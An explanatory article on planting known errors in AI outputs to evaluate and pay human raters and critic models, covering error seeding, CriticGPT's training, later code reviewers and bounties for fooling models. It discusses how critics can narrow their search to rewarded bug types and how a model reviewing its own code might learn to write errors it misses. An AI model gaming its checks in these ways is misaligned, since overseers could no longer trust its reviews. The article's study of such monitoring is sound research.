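# Rewarding the detection of errors planted in AI outputs

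## Why plant errors and pay for finding them

AI developers pay people to check what their models write, and they also train other models to do the checking. Both kinds of checker need to be evaluated, which is difficult because ordinary output comes without a list of its mistakes. One remedy is to plant some mistakes, keep a record of them, and reward the checker for finding them. Software engineers, airport security agencies and crowd-work platforms (which give small paid tasks to large numbers of people) used this method before AI developers did.

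### The payment problem

Suppose a company hires someone to look for mistakes in a model's answers, and the checker reports "no errors" in one answer. The checker may have spent forty minutes on it or not looked at all. The company cannot tell which without repeating the check, and repeating every check would leave little reason to hire the checker.

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, used a restaurant to illustrate the same difficulty. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night and report any mismatch. If she pays him the same amount whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie or to count the money. If she pays a bonus for every mismatch, he can report one each night without looking. A bonus for nights with no mismatch would also let him collect it without counting.

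Hourly pay corresponds to Ann's flat wage. Employers usually want to supplement it, and the obvious way is to have an expert check a sample of the work. This helps when answers are plainly right or wrong, but much less when workers must say which of two answers is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that expert checks perform poorly for such comparisons because workers' preferences differ, so disagreeing with the expert need not mean a worker was careless. The company also can't rely on the trained model's performance, which is an indirect and noisy measure of any one person's work.

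A bounty pays for each error that somebody else confirms. Software companies offer bounties for security bugs, and *ERROR*, a project at the University of Bern, applies the idea to published psychology papers. Its investigators receive a base rate plus a sum that depends on the severity of the errors they find. Requiring confirmation stops Bob from inventing mismatches, but every report takes the time of an expert who can recognise the error once it is pointed out. A careful check of a sound answer earns no bounty, so a report of "no errors" remains as uninformative as before. As a model improves, its errors become rarer and harder to find, so the same bounty pays for less checking. The base rate in the Bern scheme softens this problem, but it has the same weakness as a flat wage.

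Rahman's own solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till occasionally. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob can then be sure of his wage only by counting. Rahman calls this a "trick question", one to which the employer already knows the answer. Rahman notes that security agencies already superimpose images of bombs on the screens of airport baggage inspectors, and that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work platform, mixes pictures of known quality into those that workers judge.

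The arrangement needs one change to suit AI output. Under Ann's deal, Bob loses his wage if he reports a real shortfall on a night when she took nothing. That does no harm in Rahman's formal model, where the payments keep the supervised worker honest and the only lapses are those the employer ordered. But a language model makes many errors that nobody ordered. An employer who plants errors in its output can pay for reports of those errors without further inquiry, but still has to decide what to do about the checker's other reports, which again take work to confirm.

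Planting errors has other difficulties. Someone must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the output. The scheme fails if someone who knows where the errors are tells the checker, which Rahman calls collusion. The reward must be large enough to make checking worthwhile, and it must grow as planted errors become rarer. The main difficulty is that the company pays people to find errors it already knows about, in the hope of learning about the others.

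### The terms, on one piece of code

For example, a user asks a model to write a short function that computes a library fine, and one character is added to the function after the model writes it.

```python
def late_fee(days_late):
    """50 cents for each day after a 3-day grace period, 10 dollars at most."""
    fee = 0.50 * (days_late - 3)
    return min(fee, 100)
```

The model wrote 10 in the last line, but somebody changed it to 100 and recorded the change. A book sixty days late now costs $28.50 instead of $10. The change is a *planted error* (or seeded error), an error that someone puts into an output on purpose, recording its place and nature. The person or model that writes it is the *inserter*. The function also contains a *natural error*, one that the model made itself and nobody recorded in advance. The fine for a book one day late is minus one dollar, because no line stops it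 from falling below zero.

A *rater* is someone a company pays to judge or check outputs. A *critic* is a model that developers train or prompt to point out errors in an output. Suppose a checker of either kind complains that the function's cap is wrong and that the function charges for a book exactly three days late. The first complaint is correct. The second is a *false alarm*, a report of an error that doesn't exist, because the fine on day three is zero. *Recall* is the share of the errors present that the checker finds. Here it is one half, because the checker found one of the function's two errors. *Precision* is the share of the reported errors that are real. It is also one half, because one of the two complaints was correct.

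The employer has only the record of planted errors and so can compute neither figure, only recall on planted errors, which here is one out of one. Litvak (2026) met the same limit in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, after planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing tools. He could count how many planted errors each tool caught, but not how many of its other comments were right, because the papers had faults of their own that nobody had catalogued.

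Scoring every complaint outside the record of planted errors as a false alarm would penalise a checker who noticed the negative fine. This problem arises in practice. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on AI-written scientific code, with 65 planted defects and 69 control changes with no planted defect. Most of the objections to the controls were about real weaknesses in the code or its tests. A catch also needs a definition, because a checker can reject faulty code for the wrong reason. In the same test, a language model therefore compared each stated reason with the planted defect. For one of the pipeline's reviewers, the two matched in 44 of 46 rejections.

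The *seeding rate* is the share of items that carry a planted error. If the inserter alters one function in ten, the rate is 10%. A *tell* is a feature that lets a rater recognize a planted error without checking the content. If the inserter always changes a number in the last line, a rater who notices this can look only there and collect the reward. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied hidden questions with known answers, which serve the same purpose as planted errors. They conclude that such questions should have answers that are certain and should look like the ordinary questions. In their trial with 90 online workers, success on disguised questions separated accurate workers from inaccurate ones more sharply than success on items that openly told the worker which option to choose.

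*Transfer* is the extent to which recall on planted errors carries over to natural errors. The checker of the library function showed no transfer, since it found the planted error (the altered cap) but missed the natural one (the negative fine). This is because the wrong cap contradicts a number two lines above it, whereas the natural error is a missing line. An inserter can also imitate omissions by deleting things, as Litvak did after the tools detected his first, simpler set of errors too easily. The seven errors that no tool caught in the final set were all omissions.

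A *catch payment* rewards a checker for reporting a planted error, and an *evasion payment* rewards an inserter for a real error that the checker misses.

### Mills's error seeding

In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills of IBM introduced software engineering to the idea of measuring a search by planting things to be found. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits him with the suggestion and traces the method to wildlife counts. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what share of the population they marked. Mills proposed adding marked individuals from outside, which in a program means planting errors that the tester does not know about.

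The estimate takes one line:

natural errors in total = natural errors found / recall on planted errors

Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky (1982), in *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, give the estimated total of natural errors in a program as E = I × S / K, where S is the number of errors planted, K the number of planted errors that testing uncovers, and I the number of natural errors it uncovers. Suppose an inserter plants 20 errors and a tester finds 15 of them, a recall of 75%, together with 30 natural errors. If the tester found natural errors at the same rate, those 30 are 75% of the total, so the program had 40 natural errors and 10 are still in it.

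If natural errors are only half as easy to find as planted ones, recall on them is 37.5%, the total is 80, and the tester missed 50. The tester's counts are 15 and 30 in both cases, so the tester can't tell from them which case is true. Chance matters less here, since finding two more or two fewer planted errors would have moved the estimate to about 35 or 46. It matters a good deal when the numbers are smaller. In an example from the Air Force report, a program has 100 errors, 20 of them planted, and a tester finds 25. If 4, 5 or 6 of those 25 are planted, the estimate for the whole program is 125, 100 or 83.

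Planting more errors reduces the role of chance. A software-testing guide from the US National Bureau of Standards (NBS) reproduces Mills's formula for the case in which the tester finds every planted error. If the tester finds all S planted errors and no more than E natural ones, the confidence that the program has at most E natural errors is S / (S + E + 1). If the tester finds all 99 planted errors and no natural ones, confidence that the program has no natural errors is 99%. With only 9 planted errors, confidence is just 45% even for the weaker claim that the program has at most 10 natural errors. These figures rest on the same assumption as the estimate, that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the planted errors are easier or harder to find, planting more of them makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it.

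Engineers doubted that assumption early. Adrion and colleagues noted that the errors that survive debugging are often subtle, deep errors of logic, unlike the ones people plant. According to the Air Force report, when a tester can find only the easier bugs, the method in effect counts only those, so the estimate is too low. The objection is probably stronger for a capable language model, because its output contains few of the simple mistakes that are easiest to plant.

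Adrion and colleagues list three proposals for making planted errors more like real ones: choosing the lines to corrupt at random, replanting errors that earlier testing had found, and having two people test the same program so that the errors one finds serve as the planted errors for the other. They doubt that the first two would make discovered and undiscovered errors equally easy to find, and they observe that two testers seldom work differently enough for the third. Litvak considers applying the estimate separately to each type of error. If AI reviewers catch 10% of a type on average, the estimated total for that type would be ten times the number they report. He doubts that this would work yet, because when every reviewer misses a type, there are no reported errors to multiply.

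### Paying a person and training a critic

Mills planted errors to count how many a program contained. In *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971), Gerald Weinberg proposed planting them to motivate programmers, who have a stronger reason to look for errors when they know that somebody else has put some in the program. A catch payment adds a financial reason, and its main effect is to increase effort. The rater may already be able to find the error and be deciding whether to bother. Liu and colleagues model the problem this way, with the rater choosing a level of commitment that the company cannot observe. If the same reading uncovers both planted and natural errors, the company also gets the natural ones found when it pays raters to look for planted ones.

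Developers train a critic model by using a numerical reward to adjust its parameters, so that it more often produces reports like those that were well rewarded. This changes the critic's ability and reporting habits, and there is no shirking to overcome in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's CriticGPT, for example, learned to criticise code partly from bugs that people had inserted. If skill at finding planted errors transfers poorly to natural ones, a human rater can still read the whole output if asked to, but a critic may have no other skill. Clues that an error was planted are also more dangerous with a critic, because training strengthens its reliance on any pattern that goes with reward, including patterns that neither the inserter nor the developer has noticed. However, a developer can test a finished critic on a separate collection of natural errors as often as necessary, and discard it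 if it does badly.

If raters and critics are rewarded for catching errors but not penalized for false alarms, they do best by reporting every conceivable fault. The employer or developer then has to penalize false alarms, and to do that someone must work out which of the reported faults that don't match a planted error are real.

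## CriticGPT: a critic trained on bugs that people inserted

CriticGPT was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find errors in ChatGPT's code, mostly using code in which contractors had planted bugs (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). OpenAI trained its chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a chatbot's answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well with the reward model. When people overlook an error, the chatbot is rewarded for an answer that only looks right. OpenAI wanted a critic that could point out such errors before people judged the answers.

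### Misleading summaries in 2022

OpenAI had already used planted errors to test an earlier critic. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models to imitate people's written criticisms of short summaries. They then asked contractors to look for flaws in three kinds of summary: one by a model, an honest one by a contractor, and one that the same contractor wrote to mislead. The contractor recorded the flaw in the misleading summary, which had to be clearly wrong but slow to expose, for instance because it left out an important detail that readers easily overlook. Half of the contractors searching for flaws saw up to eight criticisms by the model, and the other half saw none.

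Contractors with the model's help wrote about 50% more criticisms. They found 45% of the planted flaws with help and 27% without, each figure uncertain by about five points. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the other criticisms were valid. They accepted 71% of those written with help and 73% of those written without, so the additional criticisms were about as good as the rest, even though people who see eight suggestions may accept some false ones.

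### How the contractors planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues moved from summaries to code, and from testing with planted errors to training with them. They took ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, most of them short, and kept those in which at least half the lines were Python. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

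A contractor edited an answer to add a subtle bug, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing the code. The contractor also ran a critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but McAleese and colleagues report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the researchers. The researchers updated the critic twice during the project, so many of the bugs were tested against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT.

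The rule is lenient and mostly removes bugs that the critic finds almost every time. If the critic finds a bug with probability p on each of three independent tries, it misses at least once with probability 1 − p³. A bug that it finds half the time therefore passes in 87.5% of cases, and one that it finds 90% of the time still passes in 27%. Removing those bugs that are almost always found is probably enough for training, because reinforcement learning needs examples on which the critic sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If it never finds a bug, there is no successful critique to reward.

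The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own descriptions of the planted bugs. Contractors didn't see who had written which critique, but they presumably recognised their own words, and they typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

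- whether it named the planted bug
- whether it missed any other clear and severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick or a false alarm
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the others.

OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings. It then used reinforcement learning to train the critic so that its critiques scored higher with the reward model. Most of the training data came from code with planted bugs, and the rest from unaltered code.

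### Why a known bug helps raters agree

Someone comparing two critiques of ordinary code has to work out which complaints are true, how serious they are, and what both critiques missed. A planted bug makes part of this easy, because the rater can check whether each critique named it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors judging the same critiques agreed much more about whether a critique named the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Contractors also agreed more about which critique was better overall when they knew of a bug. They often disagreed about this when the code was a low-rated answer drawn at random from ChatGPT's training data and came with no bug description.

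Agreement among raters matters because a reward model can't learn a consistent preference from people who contradict one another. OpenAI tested this by training critics only on comparisons from unaltered code. These critics were far worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements produced a poor reward model. They used GPT-4 as the judge in this test and did not repeat it with human judges.

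This is the study's most direct evidence that planting bugs helps a critic find natural ones. However, it doesn't show whether the critic improved because the bugs were planted or because the raters knew what they were. Carefully described natural bugs would also have given the raters something to check against, and OpenAI did not train a critic on those alone. Raters who agree can also be wrong, because those who share a description can all prefer the critique that names the planted bug and overlook a worse error that ChatGPT made by itself.

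### Who is rewarded for what

OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs and to rate critiques. McAleese and colleagues report no per-bug bonus, either for bugs that a contractor caught or for bugs that got past the critic. The one-in-three rule was a requirement for a bug, not a payment for evading the critic. To check quality, OpenAI required contractors to explain their ratings and had a more experienced colleague review some of their tasks, a median of 14% per contractor.

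The people OpenAI compared with CriticGPT were therefore not paid for each bug they caught. Their results measure what experienced contractors find under ordinary conditions, and such a payment might have improved those results. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models.

CriticGPT's reward was the reward model's score, which reflected contractors' overall preferences, and no rule gave it a point for naming a planted bug. OpenAI had instructed the contractors to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks. Naming the planted bug helped because contractors who had its description in front of them tended to prefer critiques that named it. Inventing other bugs lowered the score to the extent that contractors noticed. Because a person judges the whole critique, this method also covers complaints about anything other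 than the planted bugs, but OpenAI had to pay for those judgements throughout several months of data collection.

### CriticGPT and the human reviewers

For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques, taking a median of about fifty minutes on each. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4% of them. On code with planted bugs, other contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found many more of the planted bugs than people did. Since ordinary ChatGPT had not been trained on planted bugs, much of the models' lead did not come from that training.

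McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the human results, in order of importance: people made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. Few comments could be a sign of low effort, although fifty minutes is a long time to spend on a short piece of code.

The training itself also made a large difference in finding planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues estimated that a model not trained as a critic would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training on text to match CriticGPT at this task. They call the estimate a naive extrapolation.

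On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time, and to ChatGPT's 62.7% of the time. McAleese and colleagues give a 69% confidence interval of 60.5% to 65.1% for the comparison with human critiques. The more usual 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%, which is still above half. OpenAI also gave some contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft, which they could cut, edit or extend. Raters preferred the results to critiques by unassisted contractors 60.4% of the time.

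OpenAI then tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

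The result is encouraging because at least one person had missed these natural errors and CriticGPT had trained mainly on bugs in code. But the fourfold difference probably exaggerates how much the critic helped. The 24% is a share of the answers CriticGPT had objected to, whereas the 6% comes from a check with no such selection. Some contractors may also have believed a false complaint. *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, acknowledged that people sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a bug the critic invented.

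### How much carried over to natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues compared the planted bugs with natural ones, which came from code that an earlier rater had scored low while pointing out a clear fault. The planted bugs were more severe on average, and people's critiques of the code containing them were less often comprehensive. Engineers in the early 1980s had expected planted errors to be easier than the errors that survive debugging. OpenAI's planted bugs were harder than its natural ones, but that comparison includes only natural bugs that somebody had already caught.

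This selection biases the test because it leaves out every bug that all the human raters missed, and those are the bugs for which OpenAI most needs a critic. CriticGPT's success on the set is therefore likely to overstate its success on all natural bugs. The selection also favours the human reviewers, because it includes only bugs that people can find. Raters preferred the models to people by a smaller margin on natural bugs than on planted ones, and part of that difference may come from the reviewers' easier task rather than from worse performance by the critic.

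An appendix to the study examines transfer more closely by plotting how reliably each model named planted bugs against how often its critiques of code with natural bugs were comprehensive. The version of CriticGPT that had only reinforcement learning, without the search procedure that OpenAI added later, improved on ChatGPT more for planted bugs than for natural ones. On code with natural bugs, its critiques could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs.

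The reward probably encouraged this. If contractors rarely planted a certain type of error, a comment about such an error rarely matched the bug described to the rater, who might have counted it as a nitpick. A critic in training could then score higher by leaving out such comments. McAleese and colleagues offer two further explanations for the less comprehensive critiques. The critic had come to make fewer but more reliable complaints overall, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with more computation.

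To remove that last difference, they trained a version of ChatGPT with a setup closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT still had better precision and recall on natural bugs, even without the added search. Training on planted bugs therefore improved the detection of natural ones, but narrowed it towards the types that contractors had chosen to plant. The size of the loss is hard to state, because the results for planted and natural bugs can't be divided to give a rate of transfer. The first measured whether a critique named one particular bug, and the second measured whether it missed any severe problem.

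In one experiment, McAleese and colleagues avoided relying on bugs that people had noticed. They took difficult competition-style programming problems, which come with tests that show whether a solution works, and sampled ChatGPT many times on each to get one solution that passed and one that failed. Contractors had twenty minutes to pick the working solution without running the code. Critiques of both solutions gave them no statistically significant help.

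The errors in the failed solutions were natural, and no person had to find them first for them to be included in the test. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problem was an imbalance in computation, because ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution and the critic had one attempt to judge it. They also used an early critic without the later search procedure, so the final CriticGPT might have done better. Still, the result leaves open whether the critic can help with errors that people struggle to see, and testing it on bugs that people had already caught can't answer that question. McAleese and colleagues list the difference between planted and natural errors among the main limitations of their method, and suggest that training models to insert errors might reduce that difference.

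### Could the critic recognise tampering?

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI checked the planted bugs for obvious tells by training language models to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. They trained these models on pairs of good and bad code, and added examples from other sources to make them as accurate as possible. Small models still did poorly, and accuracy improved steadily with size.

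The poor results of small models are reasonable evidence that the inserted bugs have no crude tells, such as unusual spacing or a habit of changing the last line, because a small model could probably learn a pattern that simple. The better results of larger models are ambiguous. These models may be better at finding bugs, which is a legitimate way to identify altered code, or they may detect that a person's edit differs in style from the code around it.

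Two experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. One would test whether the classifier also flags harmless edits made by contractors. The other would train a classifier to tell planted bugs from natural ones, instead of altered code from unaltered code. McAleese and colleagues report neither experiment.

They do report a result that makes it less likely that the critics relied heavily on tells. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues also hoped to use the classifiers to measure, for code, a gap that Saunders and colleagues had studied between a model's ability to recognize a poor answer and its ability to explain why the answer is poor. Saunders and colleagues had found no clear sign that this gap was closing in larger models. Because critics often found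 bugs that the classifier missed, McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that a classifier was a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

None of these tests would detect a critic that has narrowed its search to the types of bug people commonly plant. It still has to read the code to find those bugs, so it isn't using a tell. But its record on planted bugs would overstate its usefulness on natural ones.

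### More bugs or fewer false alarms

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug, but also a false alarm. McAleese and colleagues found that models which invented bugs more often also caught more of the planted and natural ones. People wrote far fewer nitpicks and false alarms than any model. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, and contractors who worked from CriticGPT's drafts produced fewer than CriticGPT but more than people working alone.

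One published CriticGPT critique contains a valid objection and an unwarranted one. A user had asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, would pass the check. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the user had never asked to write to them.

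To control the balance, OpenAI added a search that runs each time the critic reviews some code. The search forces the critic to quote a passage and comment on it, tries four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and continues from those. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques. It picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of passages quoted

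Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique with four comments has a score of 0.7. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique is chosen. With a modifier of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one is chosen. By adjusting the modifier, OpenAI can choose between catching more bugs and raising fewer false alarms without retraining the critic. For most of its results, it used a setting that produced four comments on average. With this search, CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs became more comprehensive than ChatGPT's.

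McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a chatbot. Testing them was too expensive, because OpenAI would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings for each setting and train a chatbot on each. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of bugs caught and false alarms than the model did at any setting, because they deleted some of its false alarms, but the rate of false alarms remained high.

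### Code reviewers since 2024

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it was starting to add similar models to the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers. By late 2025 it also had a different code reviewer in everyday use, trained as part of its Codex programming models. Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, described the new reviewer with Arnesen and other colleagues in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025). The post credits the earlier research with shaping the new methods, but calls CriticGPT unsuitable for practical deployment because it was designed for simpler tasks. While CriticGPT read a short piece of code, the Codex reviewer can search all of a project's files and run the program, and both abilities helped it catch more serious faults with fewer false alarms.

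Trębacz and colleagues don't mention using planted bugs to train or test this reviewer. They asked people to judge its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They also measured its recall on faults in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. This second test shares the bias of CriticGPT's natural bugs, since it contains only faults that somebody has already recognised. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether a new finding is correct. The reviewer's recall on this test was higher for human-written code than for code written by Codex.

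They also chose precision over recall, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. In their formula, a comment is worth making if

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

is greater than zero. If fixing the bug early saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm worth another 10, the reviewer should speak up when the chance that it is right exceeds about 29%. Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priority for automatic checks during the training of a code-writing model. There, no programmer has to read the false alarms, and catching as many errors as possible matters more.

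Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the post, described how OpenAI uses the reviewer on every code change proposed internally. OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to evaluate the reviewer's comments, but Trębacz found that they struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. Trębacz had the same difficulty even with familiar code, and once took an hour to discover that a comment that had seemed wrong was right. CriticGPT's raters could avoid this difficulty because they had planted the bugs themselves. OpenAI now also looks at how programmers respond to comments, and Trębacz suggests using those responses as a further training signal.

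Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. These figures are some evidence of the reviewer's precision but little evidence of its recall, because programmers can't react to comments it never made. OpenAI also tracks how often accepted code later needs repair, which is an indirect sign of missed bugs. Trębacz warned that programmers were beginning to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to write errors that it does not catch.

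Other companies measure their reviewers in a similar way. Cursor, which makes a reviewer called Bugbot, ran 40 major experiments and raised the share of reported bugs that programmers fixed from 52% to over 70%. The number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7 over the same period, so the improvement did not come from reporting fewer bugs. In a later comparison by Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, programmers fixed 78% of the bugs that Bugbot reported and 45% of those that Codex reported. Cursor was comparing its own product with its rivals, and it used a language model to decide whether programmers had fixed each bug. Zhao also treats every unfixed bug as a false alarm, although programmers may ignore a correct comment.

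False alarms remain a problem for much newer models than CriticGPT. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) introduced a review tool and compared it with others on a benchmark with a fixed list of known issues:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview, with various models | 25–38% | 12–20% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
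| Codex | 28% | 5% |

Every reviewer in the table found fewer than a third of the known issues. The precision figures may be too low if the list of known issues is incomplete.

OpenAI has continued to use planted errors. Its *Introducing Aardvark* presented a reviewer, renamed Codex Security in March 2026, that looks for security flaws. In tests, the reviewer found 92% of a collection of known and planted flaws. OpenAI gives no separate figures for the two kinds, so the rate for known flaws could be lower, and the 92% figure provides no evidence about transfer.

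Developers can also obtain a reviewer without planting bugs. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* recommends giving written instructions to GPT-5.5, a general model. In *SWE-Review*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small open reviewer on 8,914 code review records. They found that adding review data to a model's training also made it better at fixing bugs.

Researchers still train models on planted bugs, though often a program inserts them instead of contractors like OpenAI's. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), a model plants the bugs. *BuggyMLE* (2026) used projects with planted bugs to train a model to find and repair faults in machine-learning code. In one example, the only planted bug added random noise to the final predictions but didn't change the scores on the validation data. The trained model inspected the code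 that produced the predictions and removed the noise within 12 steps, while the untrained model kept trying to improve the validation scores.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a simpler task in which the model either declares a short program correct or gives an input that makes it fail. Software planted each bug by changing one place in a correct solution, such as a comparison or a constant, and kept only changes that made the solution fail a test. Half of the 11,076 training examples contained a bug and half were correct. The model receives 0.3 for answering "correct" on any program, a larger reward for a valid failing input on a faulty one, and nothing otherwise. If the larger reward is 1, claiming a bug has the higher expected reward only when the model has more than a 30% chance of proving it. A computer checks the claim by running the altered program and the original solution on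 the same input, so no rater has to decide whether a complaint is a false alarm. That check requires a correct solution, which OpenAI lacked for most of the questions people asked ChatGPT.

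## People paid to write errors that a checker misses

The contractors who planted bugs for OpenAI earned no bonus when CriticGPT missed one. An evasion payment adds that bonus. Without it, someone paid a fixed sum per bug can earn the full amount just by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Catching only such bugs is weak evidence that a checker works well.

The documented schemes of this type pay people to fool a model with hard inputs, such as web pages that it misjudges or questions that it answers wrongly. The mistakes are the model's own, not bugs planted in its output. But the people writing the inputs have the same reason to look for a model's weak points as someone planting bugs, and researchers have measured how this affects what they write.

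### What the employer has to settle

Suppose an inserter alters a model-written function, a checker approves the altered version, and the inserter claims $10. Before paying, the employer has to know that the error is real. For code, the inserter can supply an input on which the original function works and the altered one fails. For a summary or a legal answer, a person usually has to decide whether the change is an error. That person should gain nothing from either verdict, so it can't be the inserter or anyone whose pay depends on the checker's record.

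The employer also has to define a miss. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had workers write questions about a short passage and highlight the right answers, while a model tried to answer the same questions. Each score combined the share of the model's words that appeared in the worker's answer with the share of the worker's words that appeared in the model's. The model's answer counted as correct if the score was above 40%. If the worker highlighted "New York" and the model answered "New York City", the score was 80%, so the worker earned nothing for the difference in wording.

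There should be a limit on how often an inserter can resubmit the same error, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. A critic that misses an error 20% of the time has an 89% chance of missing it at least once in ten tries. Without a limit, an inserter could earn the bonus by resubmitting an error that the critic usually catches.

A miss can also be an accident of one model's training. Bartolo and colleagues retrained the model BERT on the same data with a different random starting point, and the new copy correctly answered 19.7% of a set of questions that the original had always got wrong. Other misses depend on the wording. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), which uses language models to rewrite problems until other models fail, labels a failure "fragile" if a small change of wording could undo it. An employer could withhold the bonus for fragile misses, but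 this would require more test runs.

### How the bonus changes what people write

If an inserter earns $10 for each error the checker misses, a typical model mistake that it misses 20% of the time earns $2 on average, and an obscure one that it misses 70% of the time earns $7. Writing obscure errors therefore pays more per hour unless each takes at least 3.5 times as long, so the collection shifts towards obscure errors even if every inserter is honest.

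*AdversaRiskQA* (2026) is a benchmark that plants false claims in questions to see whether models correct them. One basic legal question includes the claim that police may demand identification from anyone without a reason. An advanced one includes the claim that federal communications law forbids displaying a banner that says "No National Security Letters". Far more people could be harmed by believing the first claim, but if models missed the second more often, paying writers for errors that a checker misses would favour the second.

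The drift distorts Mills's estimate, which is the number of natural errors found divided by the recall on planted errors. Suppose a batch of code contains 100 natural errors, all typical, and the critic finds 80 of them. If the planted errors are also typical, the critic finds 80% of them and the estimate is correct at 100. If the planted errors are all obscure and the critic finds only 30% of them, the estimate is 267. The employer would believe the critic had missed 187 natural errors, when it had missed 20.

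There are good reasons to accept some of this distortion. Typical errors are little help in comparing checkers that catch nearly all of them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions by subject experts for the same reason, as leading models already scored above 90% on popular tests. If one checker catches 99% of typical errors and another catches 97%, their results on 100 planted errors will differ by two on average, which chance can easily hide. If they catch 50% and 30% of obscure errors, the average difference is 20. Rare errors can also do the most damage, and ordinary sampling hardly ever finds them.

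### Finding what a hate-speech filter missed

The earliest well-documented scheme dealt with a rare but expensive error. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a test of software meant to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one in a thousand pages contain hate speech. If the software wrongly clears 5% of those, someone inspecting pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one mistake.

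Attenberg and colleagues offered workers on Mechanical Turk one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, and up to 50 cents for each page the software had misclassified. Other people, whom the researchers trusted, judged what each page contained.

Attenberg and colleagues revised the rules several times. Workers at first waited minutes or hours for a result, so the researchers started showing them the software's classification immediately. Workers then tended to submit harmless pages that the software had misclassified as hate speech, which were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Others submitted random pages and insisted that the software was wrong when it was right. In response, the researchers set a separate task for each kind of mistake, which let them reject irrelevant pages immediately. They also tied the bonus to the software's confidence, so a page it had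 misclassified with near certainty earned the full 50 cents.

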